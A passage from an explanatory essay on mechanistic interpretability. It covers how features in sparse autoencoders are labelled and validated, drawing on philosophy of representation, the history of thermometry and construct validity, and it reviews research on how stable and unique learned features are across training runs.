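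The latent may be a poor detector of French. It may also be a good detector of something narrower, such as French recipes. If 1,000 of the French tokens come from recipes and the latent fires on 940 of them, it detects French recipes with 94% precision and recall. Ten latents may also divide French between them, in which case the researchers are looking at a tenth of the right unit. Or the latent's value may depend on how strongly the preceding text suggests French, with a threshold so high that only the clearest cases pass it. The counts in the table are compatible with all four explanations.

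Reading the tokens behind the counts helps. If "French recipes" still scores about 94% on text that nobody had seen when they proposed it, that narrower description becomes much more plausible. But precision and recall alone aren't enough to choose a description. A broader property always has at least as much precision as a narrower one it contains, and "any token at all" has a precision of 100%. The useless description "the tokens on which this latent fires" scores 100% on both measures.

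Different descriptions of a feature can pick out exactly the same tokens. A detector of French that fires only in clear cases is active on the same inputs as a detector of clear cases of French, so testing on more text can't distinguish them. Any difference would be in how the rest of the network uses the signal.

### Mistakes and meanings

The 50 firings outside French passages raise another difficulty. Suppose they all fall on words such as "sauté" in English recipes. We could say that the latent stands for French and is wrong 50 times, or that it stands for "French, or a French cooking term in English" and is never wrong. Both descriptions are of the same vehicle, the latent, and differ only in the content they assign to it.

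Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the second description. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains it with a brain state that occurs whenever someone sees a dog. If a horse in poor light causes the same state, we naturally say the person has mistaken a horse for a dog. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents dogs or badly lit horses, and the person has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor, who raised the problem in 1987, concluded that causes alone do not determine content. When the person does see a dog, the light reflected from it and the image on the retina also help cause the state, and nothing in the chain of causes singles out the dog as what the state represents.

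Matching a whole pattern of activations to the world does not avoid the problem. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses an experiment in which Abdou and colleagues compared language models' activations for colour words with the colours. In models such as BERT, words for similar colours tended to have similar activations, and the correspondence was modest but statistically significant. Williams warns that such a match could be a coincidence, since correspondences are easy to find, or a by-product of a match with something else. These models had learned only from text, so their activations may reflect how people use colour words, and that usage may in turn reflect the colours.

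A common answer to Fodor is the teleosemantic view that a state's function determines its content. If a state evolved to indicate dogs, it represents dogs, and responding to a horse is an error. Networks did not evolve, but Landau and Keren cite Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning can also give a state its function. On this view, the latent's content depends on how its firing affects the model's predictions. If firing on "sauté" raises the probability the model gives to French text, the predictions get worse, and the firing looks like a mistake. If it raises the probability of words like "butter" and "onions", the predictions improve, and cooking terms look like part of the content.

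This is better evidence than counts because it takes the rest of the network into account, but it will not always be conclusive. Training rewards the predictions of the network as a whole, and a latent may fire on a few rare inputs without helping or harming those predictions.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned ideas like these into three requirements that researchers can test. A pattern of activations represents a property if

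- it carries information about the property,
- the system uses that information to perform its task, and
- the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding illustrates the last requirement with an imagined error. BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. The suggestion makes sense only if something in BERT can represent a noun as a verb.

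The latent in the example easily meets the information requirement. When it fires, the chance that the token is French rises from 1% to 95%. It also carries information about French recipes, so meeting the requirement doesn't show which of the two it represents. "Information" must be meant in this loose, statistical sense. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true, which would leave no room for misrepresentation.

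Researchers test whether a model uses information by removing it from the activations and seeing whether the model performs worse. They can test for misrepresentation by putting the pattern for French into the activations for an English passage and seeing whether the model treats the passage as French. These interventions have the same weakness as counts if they change several properties together. For example, removing "French" from an activation may also remove "recipe". Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that iterative null space projection, a popular technique for removing a property, fails to separate the proposed content from other content that accompanies it.

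*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the third requirement, the possibility of misrepresentation, is unnecessary because misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the requirement redundant for identifying beliefs. For latents, however, the requirement is useful in practice, because if a firing can never be wrong, a researcher can expand a label to cover every unexpected firing, and nothing will ever count against it.

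### How scientists measured temperature without a standard

Other fields lacked a standard to check against before interpretability did. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of thermometry, describes this problem for temperature. We cannot see temperature, so we infer it from something we can see, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference relies on a law connecting the two, but we can't test that law without already knowing the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

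Thermometers with different liquids could agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagree everywhere in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, one with alcohol read 44 and one with water read 26. In 1772 De Luc tried to find the right liquid by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature each mixture should have. On a scale with 80 degrees between freezing and boiling, the mercury thermometer read 38.6 where his calculation gave 40, and the water thermometer read 19.2, so mercury looked best. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, which John Dalton and others disputed.

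In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test. If a type of thermometer is accurate, he reasoned, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, two mercury thermometers made of different glass read 354°C and 360.5°C. Two air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. The test assumed only that a real physical property has a single value in a given situation, so it needed no theory of heat.

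Agreement did not prove that the air thermometer was correct. As the NYU notes point out, Regnault never established that air expands evenly as it warms. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes Chang's view that no final proof was available, and that scientists had to judge when the instruments agreed well enough to support further work. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which scientists start from knowledge they cannot fully justify and use it to build better knowledge.

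Interpretability researchers can apply Regnault's test by training several autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether the same latents appear. Agreement is limited evidence, however, because the autoencoders share a training objective that favours certain descriptions, just as air thermometers share any unevenness in the expansion of air. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are sparse and linear. Some agreement between autoencoders may come from that assumption.

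Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers who study neural networks can observe every value exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly and intervene anywhere. Regnault lacked these advantages. But thermometry began with one quantity that people could already feel, so they could roughly rank objects from cold to hot before they had any instrument. An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of latents, and researchers have no such starting point for most of them.

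The assumption of a single value is also less secure for features than for temperature. In the earlier numerical example, two latents described an activation almost exactly and four described it perfectly. Chang considers the possibility that several types of thermometer could each have passed Regnault's test but disagreed with one another, which would have left no clear winner. Autoencoders with different designs or penalties could leave researchers in the same position.

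### Construct validity

Psychologists have no physical standard for the quantities they measure. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it accurately reflects the phenomenon it is intended to measure (Kearns 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben 2026) describes Cronbach and Meehl's influential 1955 account, in which a construct such as reasoning ability gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a web of expected relations to other constructs and to things that people can observe. Researchers then check whether the test scores follow the expected pattern.

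*The Proxy Presumption* (2026) distinguishes two parts of this check. A measure has *convergent validity* if it correlates with related concepts, and *discriminant validity* if it is distinct from things it should not be measuring. If the latent in the example stands for French, it should be more active where a separate language-identification program detects French, and it should not respond equally to Spanish, accented letters or recipes in any language. Its convergent validity is poor, since it fires on only 10 of the 9,000 French tokens outside recipes. The table does not show how often it fires on recipes in other languages, so we cannot tell whether it responds to French recipes or to recipes in general.

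The comparison with psychology is useful mainly because it makes researchers state what a label predicts. But psychologists usually choose a construct before they design a test for it. A researcher who starts with a latent and looks for a property to match it has so many to choose from that one will probably fit. Correlations are therefore much better evidence for a label if the researcher writes down which ones to expect before looking at the results.

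Psychologists infer something hidden inside a person from behaviour, while interpretability researchers can see inside a network but do not know what it means. This access makes a more demanding standard feasible. For Denny Borsboom, a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben contrasts this with Cronbach and Meehl's account, and considers Borsboom's standard too demanding for broad capabilities of language models, such as reasoning. For a latent, however, researchers can test the causal part directly, for example by translating a French recipe into English and checking whether the latent stops firing. Even this result has more than one explanation, because the translation changes the individual words as well as the language.

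### Is there a true set of features?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network contains a definite, though implicit, explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the computations it performs on its learned representations. In their view, researchers should try to extract this explanation. Matching the network's outputs is not enough, because an explanation is faithful only to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's at each layer. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists could not see but had to posit to explain what they saw. But they accept that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts and aims of the person who wants it.

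Barez and colleagues leave open whether there is an objective ground truth for explanations of neural networks, and list this among the field's unsolved problems. They point out that calling a feature a "borzoi detector" may reflect a subjective human choice, and that several mechanisms can explain the same behaviour while fitting every observed causal relationship. Researchers also choose how abstract an explanation should be. Barez and colleagues ask whether the field should accept several valid interpretations or expect only one. Williams and colleagues, who reject the search for a single true decomposition, would accept several.

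Both sides can agree that a network's weights and activations are matters of fact, and that a description can get them wrong. They disagree about what to do when two different descriptions are both accurate. In the earlier example, the red cubes and blue eggs could be described exactly by colour and shape, or by a separate feature for each kind of object. Matching the activations more closely cannot settle which set of features is the true one. Someone who believes there is a true set needs another principle, such as choosing the most compact description, and a reason to think that the network follows it.

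Barez and colleagues propose a framework for evaluating claims that does not depend on the answer. It has five parts:

| Part | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Does the importance that a method assigns to a component match the component's effect? | Correlation between assigned importance and measured effect |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of inputs on which changing them has a meaningful effect |
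| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between runs with different random starting points |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost when researchers remove them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in people's predictions of the model's behaviour |

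Barez and colleagues use the term "ground truth" for one quantity in this framework, the effect of an intervention. To calculate it, researchers measure the model's performance before and after replacing the values of some components, then subtract. The result is exact, but it depends on the replacement values they choose, and it shows what a component does but not what it means. None of the framework's five parts compares the components with a list of true features, so two different sets of features could do well on all five. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge that other measures would be reasonable and that the thresholds for success may be arbitrary.

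For some purposes, we don't need to know whether a true set of features exists. Someone who wants to flag every French word can reject the latent in the example because of its 9.5% recall, whatever it stands for. Claims that a network lacks something are harder to support. Barez and colleagues imagine researchers who search an autoencoder, or a similar stand-in for the network, for a deception mechanism and find none. The network may still have one, because a stand-in can reproduce a network's outputs while computing them differently. A complete list of the network's own features would remove this doubt only if the researchers could show that the list was the right one.

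## Whether activations determine one set of features

Suppose the linear representation hypothesis is exactly true of some layer. The layer's activations still do not show which directions its features have. Let the columns of a table A be the true directions, and let z be the list of their values on some input, so that the activation is x = Az. Then for any invertible matrix M,

x = Az = (AM⁻¹)(Mz).

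This is a second description of the same activation, with the columns of AM⁻¹ as its directions and the entries of Mz as its values, and it is exact on every input. Some choices of M only reorder the features or change their units, but most mix the features together. Because all these descriptions reconstruct the activation exactly, the choice between them in a sparse autoencoder depends on the preference for few active latents.

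### A rotation in two dimensions

Take two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each is either absent or present with the value 1, so if we ignore inputs with neither, the activation is (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). Turning both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). If we allow negative values, the new pair also describes all three activations exactly:

| Activation | Values, original pair | Number active | Values, rotated pair | Number active |
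|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.71, −0.71 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.71, 0.71 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.41, 0 | 1 |

If a share p of inputs contains both features, the original pair has 1 + p active values on average and the rotated pair has 2 − p. The rotated pair is sparser only if p is more than one half. So a rule that prefers the sparser description picks the original features on one dataset and mixtures of them on another, although the network is the same.

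The answer also depends on how we measure sparsity. If we add up the sizes of the values, as the usual penalty does, the original pair still averages 1 + p, but the rotated pair totals 1.41 on every input. The original pair is now sparser only when p is below 0.41. A standard autoencoder cannot use negative values, but with three latents it could give each activation its own direction, as in the earlier example of the twenty pictures. Only one latent would then be active at a time, which is sparser than either pair for any value of p.

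How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If two features occur independently, each on a share q of all inputs, then both are present on q/(2 − q) of the inputs that have at least one. This fraction exceeds one half only when q is more than two thirds, and a feature that common is not sparse. Choosing the sparser of the two pairs therefore gives the right answer for rare, independent features. It is less reliable for features like "furry" and "four-legged", which mostly appear together.

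### Learning separate factors without labels

Image researchers met a more general form of this problem before sparse autoencoders became popular. They wanted networks to learn the separate factors behind a picture, such as an object's shape, position and colour, without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can do this for every possible source of data.

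They proved that for two or more independent factors, with joint density p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d), infinitely many one-to-one functions f leave the distribution of the factors unchanged but make every new factor depend on every old one. So for any process that generates images from z, another process generates the same images, with the same frequencies, from f(z). A method given only the images cannot distinguish the two processes, so if it separates the factors of one, it must mix up the factors of the other.

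The simplest case is two independent variables with the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Their joint distribution is round, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves it unchanged. The theorem also covers distributions that are not round. For example, if two independent variables are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one can transform each into a Gaussian, rotate the pair, and transform the results back so that they are again spread evenly between 0 and 1.

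The theorem allows any process for turning factors into images, which limits what it implies for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder assumes that activations are weighted sums. As Locatello and colleagues note, an older result on independent component analysis shows that weighted sums of independent, non-Gaussian factors can be separated. The theorem also requires the factors to have a density, which rules out a factor that is exactly zero on most inputs, as an ideal sparse feature would be. Sparse autoencoders could therefore still succeed, but the theorem shows that any success has to come from their assumptions being true of the network.

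Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods on seven sets of images with known factors, and repeated every setting with 50 random seeds. (A seed fixes the random numbers that a run starts from, including the network's initial weights.) The seed and the strength of the penalty affected the results more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good networks without using the labels. That difficulty also applies to sparse autoencoders. The failure rates do not, because these networks squeezed each image into ten numbers, whereas a sparse autoencoder expands an activation into thousands.

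Joshi and colleagues apply this reasoning to language models. Evidence may narrow features down only to what they call an "equivalence class", a group of descriptions that fit the evidence equally well. The size of the group depends on how much the data vary. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, even a method with a mathematical guarantee can recover only a mixture of the two.

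### When a sparse description is unique

Under some conditions, sparsity does determine one set of features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, start from the spark condition. A dictionary satisfies this condition at level k if two different lists of values, each with at most k active entries, never produce the same activation. The three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) satisfy it at level 1 but not at level 2, because one unit each of the first two directions gives the same activation as 1.41 units of the third.

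Song and colleagues adapt a theorem about such dictionaries. If two of them exactly describe a sufficiently varied set of activations, with at most k latents active for each activation, they must contain the same directions, apart from order and scale. For m latents, the theorem uses a set of k × C(m, k)² activations, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of m. With 3 active latents, that is 940,800 activations for 16 latents and about 1.6 × 10²⁴ for 16,384. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

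Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, build a more ambitious theory on the same foundation. They take the linear representation hypothesis as a postulate and make it exact. For every input, the activation equals Az, where z has at most K active entries out of M and none of them is negative. The directions must also be well behaved, in the sense that

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

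for some fixed positive γ and every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries. Two descriptions with at most K active features each differ by such a list. The condition therefore implies that different descriptions give different activations, and that very different descriptions give activations that are some distance apart.

They prove from this postulate that the features, which they call atomic, are unique in the following sense. Any exact dictionary that has no more entries than the original and never needs more than K features at a time must be the original with its entries reordered. A smaller exact dictionary must sometimes need at least 2K features at a time. They first proved restricted versions of the theorems themselves, then used AI to prove them in full generality, and published machine-checked proofs.

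The theorem requires the features to be "K-rich", meaning that for every set of K features, the values they take together must not fit inside a finite number of lower-dimensional slices, such as lines within a plane. This rules out cases like the two-dimensional example, where the two features both have the value 1 whenever they occur together. Those values lie on a single line, so one extra direction can replace the pair. If the features occurred together in every ratio, no finite list of extra directions could replace them.

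Real data cannot meet this condition exactly. The activations from any finite set of inputs lie on a finite number of lines, one through each activation, and many sets of K features may never occur together in any text. The theorem therefore describes an ideal case, and it is an empirical question whether real activations are close enough to it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion is strong enough that one might count it as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

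### The recovery principle

Nobody knows the number of features M in a real model, and it may be far larger than the number of latents in any autoencoder. Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary with too few latents still recovers the most common atomic features, provided that it allows the right number of active latents and its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Specifically, a dictionary with m latents recovers every feature whose frequency is at least a constant times the combined frequency of all the features after the m-th most common. Larger dictionaries recover more features, starting with the most common.

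They illustrate the idea with a person who has to describe daily life with a limited vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree". But describing a tree in a field would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". A vocabulary of "sidewalk" and "tree" is the same size and needs only one word for that tree, so it is better as long as trees and sidewalks sometimes occur apart. The theorem similarly requires that whenever one feature is active, any other has at least some fixed chance of being absent.

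The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features certain to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. In simulations, autoencoders recovered a much larger share of the features than the guarantee covers.

Peng and colleagues drew three predictions from the theory and tested them on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, unlike the language models in the earlier examples. The team trained TopK autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the embeddings of 90 million texts, allowing 32 active latents in the smaller autoencoders and up to 128 in the largest.

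One prediction is that many latents in a small autoencoder should reappear in every larger one. To test this, they compared the latents' directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions of length 1, and counted a value of at least 0.7 as a match. In the autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for Nemotron had matches in all five larger sizes. When they instead compared the inputs on which latents were active, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

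Another prediction is that autoencoders trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on datasets built from Wikipedia, on datasets not built from it, and on two random groupings of the datasets. Between 26% and 59% of the autoencoders' directions had matches across different training sets. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which the data vary most, the figure was usually about 1% and never above 15%, so the similarity of the data does not by itself explain the autoencoders' agreement.

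The remaining prediction is that sufficiently large autoencoders have latents for both a broad feature and the narrower ones under it. Peng and colleagues tested this with three hierarchical sets of labelled examples, covering the opening letters of words, geographical places and biological species. At every level of each hierarchy, the best single latent matched the labels most closely in the autoencoders with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

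We would expect these results if atomic features exist, and the test on different texts could easily have come out differently. But the results do not establish the postulate, because frequent patterns in text might produce persistent latents even if the model's activations were only roughly sums of features, or if some of its features were planes. Peng and colleagues also tested only embedding models, and suggest studying the internal activations of language models as a natural next step.

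### Different seeds, different latents

Most of the evidence for instability comes from those internal activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. The latents of two autoencoders have no common order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder's directions and once for the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

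Only 30% of latents were shared between autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. For autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, 42% were shared. Paulo and Belrose then trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The overlap was smaller for larger autoencoders and for those with more active latents, and it increased with longer training.

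Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. It does not look like noise, but someone who trained only the second autoencoder would not have found it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's latents are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

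The later paper *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of this disagreement has a definite structure. The researchers trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a latent with a decoder direction at least 0.7 similar. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a latent reappeared in roughly 75% of the runs. Removing the unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones.

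Individually, the unstable directions rarely reappeared, but together they occupied much the same lower-dimensional region in every run. The formula with M would produce this pattern if the mixing took place only inside that region. For example, a network might represent the weekdays as a circle in a plane where no pair of axes is special. Each run would have to choose some axes, and the choice would depend on the seed. To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but their latents for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this shows the mechanism can cause instability, not that it causes all of it.

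More training helps only up to a point. In GPT-2, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. With less data, the disagreement can be far greater than the quality of reconstruction suggests. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Those trained on less data reconstructed activations nearly as well, but for one type of autoencoder, only 2% of latents met Paulo and Belrose's standard at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million.

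The figures rose to 67% and 83% when the only requirement was that the encoder and decoder pairings agree, with no similarity threshold. But this looser standard accepts some poor matches. For example, it paired a latent for words about medical topics with one for mathematical expressions, code and lists.

### Latents that split

Changing the size of the dictionary leads to a different kind of disagreement, since larger autoencoders often split one latent into several. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. In a well-known case, a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined whether any size gives a canonical set of units, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning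 that its members do not divide further.

One experiment tested completeness by moving latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones and measuring the change in reconstruction error. It used eight autoencoders for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Some latents reduced the error because they carried information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. Others increased it because the smaller autoencoder already had similar latents, so the same information was added twice. In GPT-2, latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller autoencoder mostly reduced the error. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the 768-latent autoencoder had a similarity of only about 0.3.

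To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of the first autoencoder's 49,152 directions. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

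The experiment on completeness is more convincing than the one with the meta-SAE. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. The directions for Einstein and for other scientists may also overlap because the model treats them similarly. An autoencoder can describe that overlap as a shared part even if the model never builds "Einstein" out of "scientist". The meta-SAE experiment does show that the latents of a large dictionary are not independent of one another, although we might have hoped that the units in a final list would be.

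Peng and colleagues explain splitting as a temporary stage. For example, a model might have a broad feature for pets and narrower ones for dogs and cats. An autoencoder with room for only one latent learns a blend that is active on all pets. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the latent for pets in general disappears. With room for three, it can learn each feature separately, so the general latent returns. Peng and colleagues call the blends molecules.

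They found this pattern for words that begin with "a". In the Gemini autoencoder with 512 latents, one latent detected 96% of the examples beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" detected only 24% of them, because a separate latent detected most of the rest. With 131,072 latents, the figure was back to 95%. But the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller autoencoders as many active latents as the largest. The tight limit on active latents seems to have caused the splitting in this case.

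### How far the results conflict

It is tempting to set Peng and colleagues' 70% against Paulo and Belrose's 30% and conclude that one of the studies must be wrong. But the studies measured different things:

| Study | Model | What differed between autoencoders | Latents | Rule for a match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models | Size | 4,096, against five larger sizes | Decoder similarity of 0.7 in every larger size | 69–73% |
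| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models | Training texts | 16,384 | Decoder similarity of 0.7 | 26–59% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Seed | 131,000 | Same partner and similarity of 0.7 in both encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | Seed | 32,768 | As above | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Seed | 16,384 | Decoder similarity of 0.7 in at least 95% of runs | 52% |
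| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 50 or 500 million tokens | Equal sizes | As Paulo and Belrose | 29% |

The difference in size may matter most. The Llama autoencoders had about 39,000 latents in common (30% of 131,000), while the small embedding autoencoder had about 2,900 persistent ones (70% of 4,096). Latents in a small dictionary are also more likely to have matches in a larger dictionary than in another of the same size, because the larger one contains more candidates.

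Both results would make sense if dictionaries had a stable core of common features and a long, unstable tail of rare ones. Several findings support this. Peng and colleagues found that more common features were more likely to persist. In GPT-2, stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. When Song and colleagues compared runs on Pythia-160M, latents' average similarity to their partners was 0.51 for the rarest and 0.96 for the most common. But Paulo and Belrose found a sizeable group of unmatched latents that were active more often than those shared by every run.

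The findings on the number of active latents are harder to reconcile. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 autoencoders averaged between 35 and 44 active latents at every size, although the largest dictionary was 128 times the size of the smallest. On Peng and colleagues' account, having so few active latents forces a large dictionary to learn molecules, so the splitting that Leask and colleagues observed would not be evidence against atomic features. Allowing more active latents should then fix the problem. But Paulo and Belrose found that this made autoencoders trained with different seeds agree less. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same: raising the number from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5% to 12%.

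The true K for GPT-2 may be lower than 80, or the theory may not fit GPT-2. We cannot tell which, because nobody knows the true K for any real model. This makes the theory hard to refute, since a defender can blame a failed prediction on the wrong choice of K. A fairer test would be to fix a method for choosing K in advance, then train dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer of a language model, using several seeds at each size. If the theory is right, the number of latents shared by all seeds should keep growing with dictionary size, and latents shared at small sizes should still be shared at large ones.

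The common similarity threshold of 0.7 can also count mixtures of features as matches. A similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle. But it still corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. In the two-dimensional example, each rotated direction has a similarity of 0.71 to one of the originals, so both would count as matches even though each is an equal mixture of the two features. More thorough mixing can fall below the threshold. For example, an equal mixture of four features has a similarity of only 0.5 to each of them.

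### Consistency as a standard

Song and colleagues propose that researchers who train autoencoders should routinely report how well different runs agree, just as they report reconstruction error. Their measure pairs up the latents of two runs one to one, takes the absolute cosine similarity of each pair, and averages:

consistency = (|cos(a₁, b₁)| + |cos(a₂, b₂)| + … + |cos(aₘ, bₘ)|) ÷ m

Here each aᵢ is paired with bᵢ, and the pairing is chosen to make the total as large as possible. Identical dictionaries score 1. The best TopK autoencoders for Pythia-160M scored about 0.80, and Song and colleagues cite this as evidence that pessimism about consistency is excessive. They chose the settings that gave the highest score, so 0.80 is an achievable score rather than a typical one.

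An average can also hide how similarity varies across latents. A score of 0.8 could mean that every latent has a fairly good match, or that four fifths have perfect matches and the rest have none. The two dictionaries in the rotation example would score 0.71. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the score alongside how often the latents are active. This helps, but reporting the full distribution of similarities would help more.

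The studies also reached different conclusions about which autoencoders are most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the standard design with ReLU and a sparsity penalty, whereas Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Ghosh and colleagues all found the reverse. This may be because many latents in Song and colleagues' standard autoencoder were hardly ever active, which lowered its average consistency. A more stable autoencoder can also explain less of the variance. In GPT-2, a standard autoencoder with 62 active latents had almost no unstable latents but explained 83% of the variance, while a TopK autoencoder with 64 active latents explained 89%.

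The proposal is worth adopting for practical reasons. If a latent appears in only one run, another researcher cannot check claims about it by training a new autoencoder, and researchers have to start interpreting latents again with each run. Measuring consistency can also reveal a failure that measuring reconstruction does not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply.

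However, consistency shows reliability and not truth, as with the agreement between Regnault's air thermometers. In Song and colleagues' tests on artificial data with known directions, agreement between runs usually rose and fell with accuracy, but not always. When the autoencoders had 160 latents for 80 true features, their average similarity was 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to each other. Every run had a good match for each true feature, but the runs used their 80 spare latents differently, so low agreement does not prove that the true features are missing.

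The opposite error, where runs agree on features the network does not have, is more worrying. It can happen in the rotation example. Suppose two teams study the same network, whose features are the original pair, and each looks for the pair of directions with the fewest active values. In the first team's texts, both features are present on 60% of inputs, so the rotated pair has 1.4 active values on average and the original pair has 1.6. Every run finds the rotated pair, and the team reports perfect consistency for two features that the network does not have. In the second team's texts, both features are present on 40% of inputs, so the averages are reversed and every run finds the original pair. Running more seeds would make each team more confident in its own result, but training on each other's texts would reveal the problem. Agreement across different data, as in Peng and colleagues' second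 test, is therefore stronger evidence than agreement across seeds.

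## Naming features from examples, and testing the names against random controls

Even when a latent reappears in every run and on every set of texts, researchers still have to name what it represents. The most common method is to look at examples. Researchers run a large collection of text through the network, record how active the latent is on each token, and pick out the ten or twenty passages where it is most active. A person or a language model reads these passages and writes a short description of what they share, such as "days of the week". The researchers then test the description on other text. If the description is good, someone who knows nothing else about the latent should be able to predict where it will be active.

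The procedure is the same for neurons and for any other direction, but it is too slow to do by hand for tens of thousands of units. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to name all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2.

### Two ways to score a name

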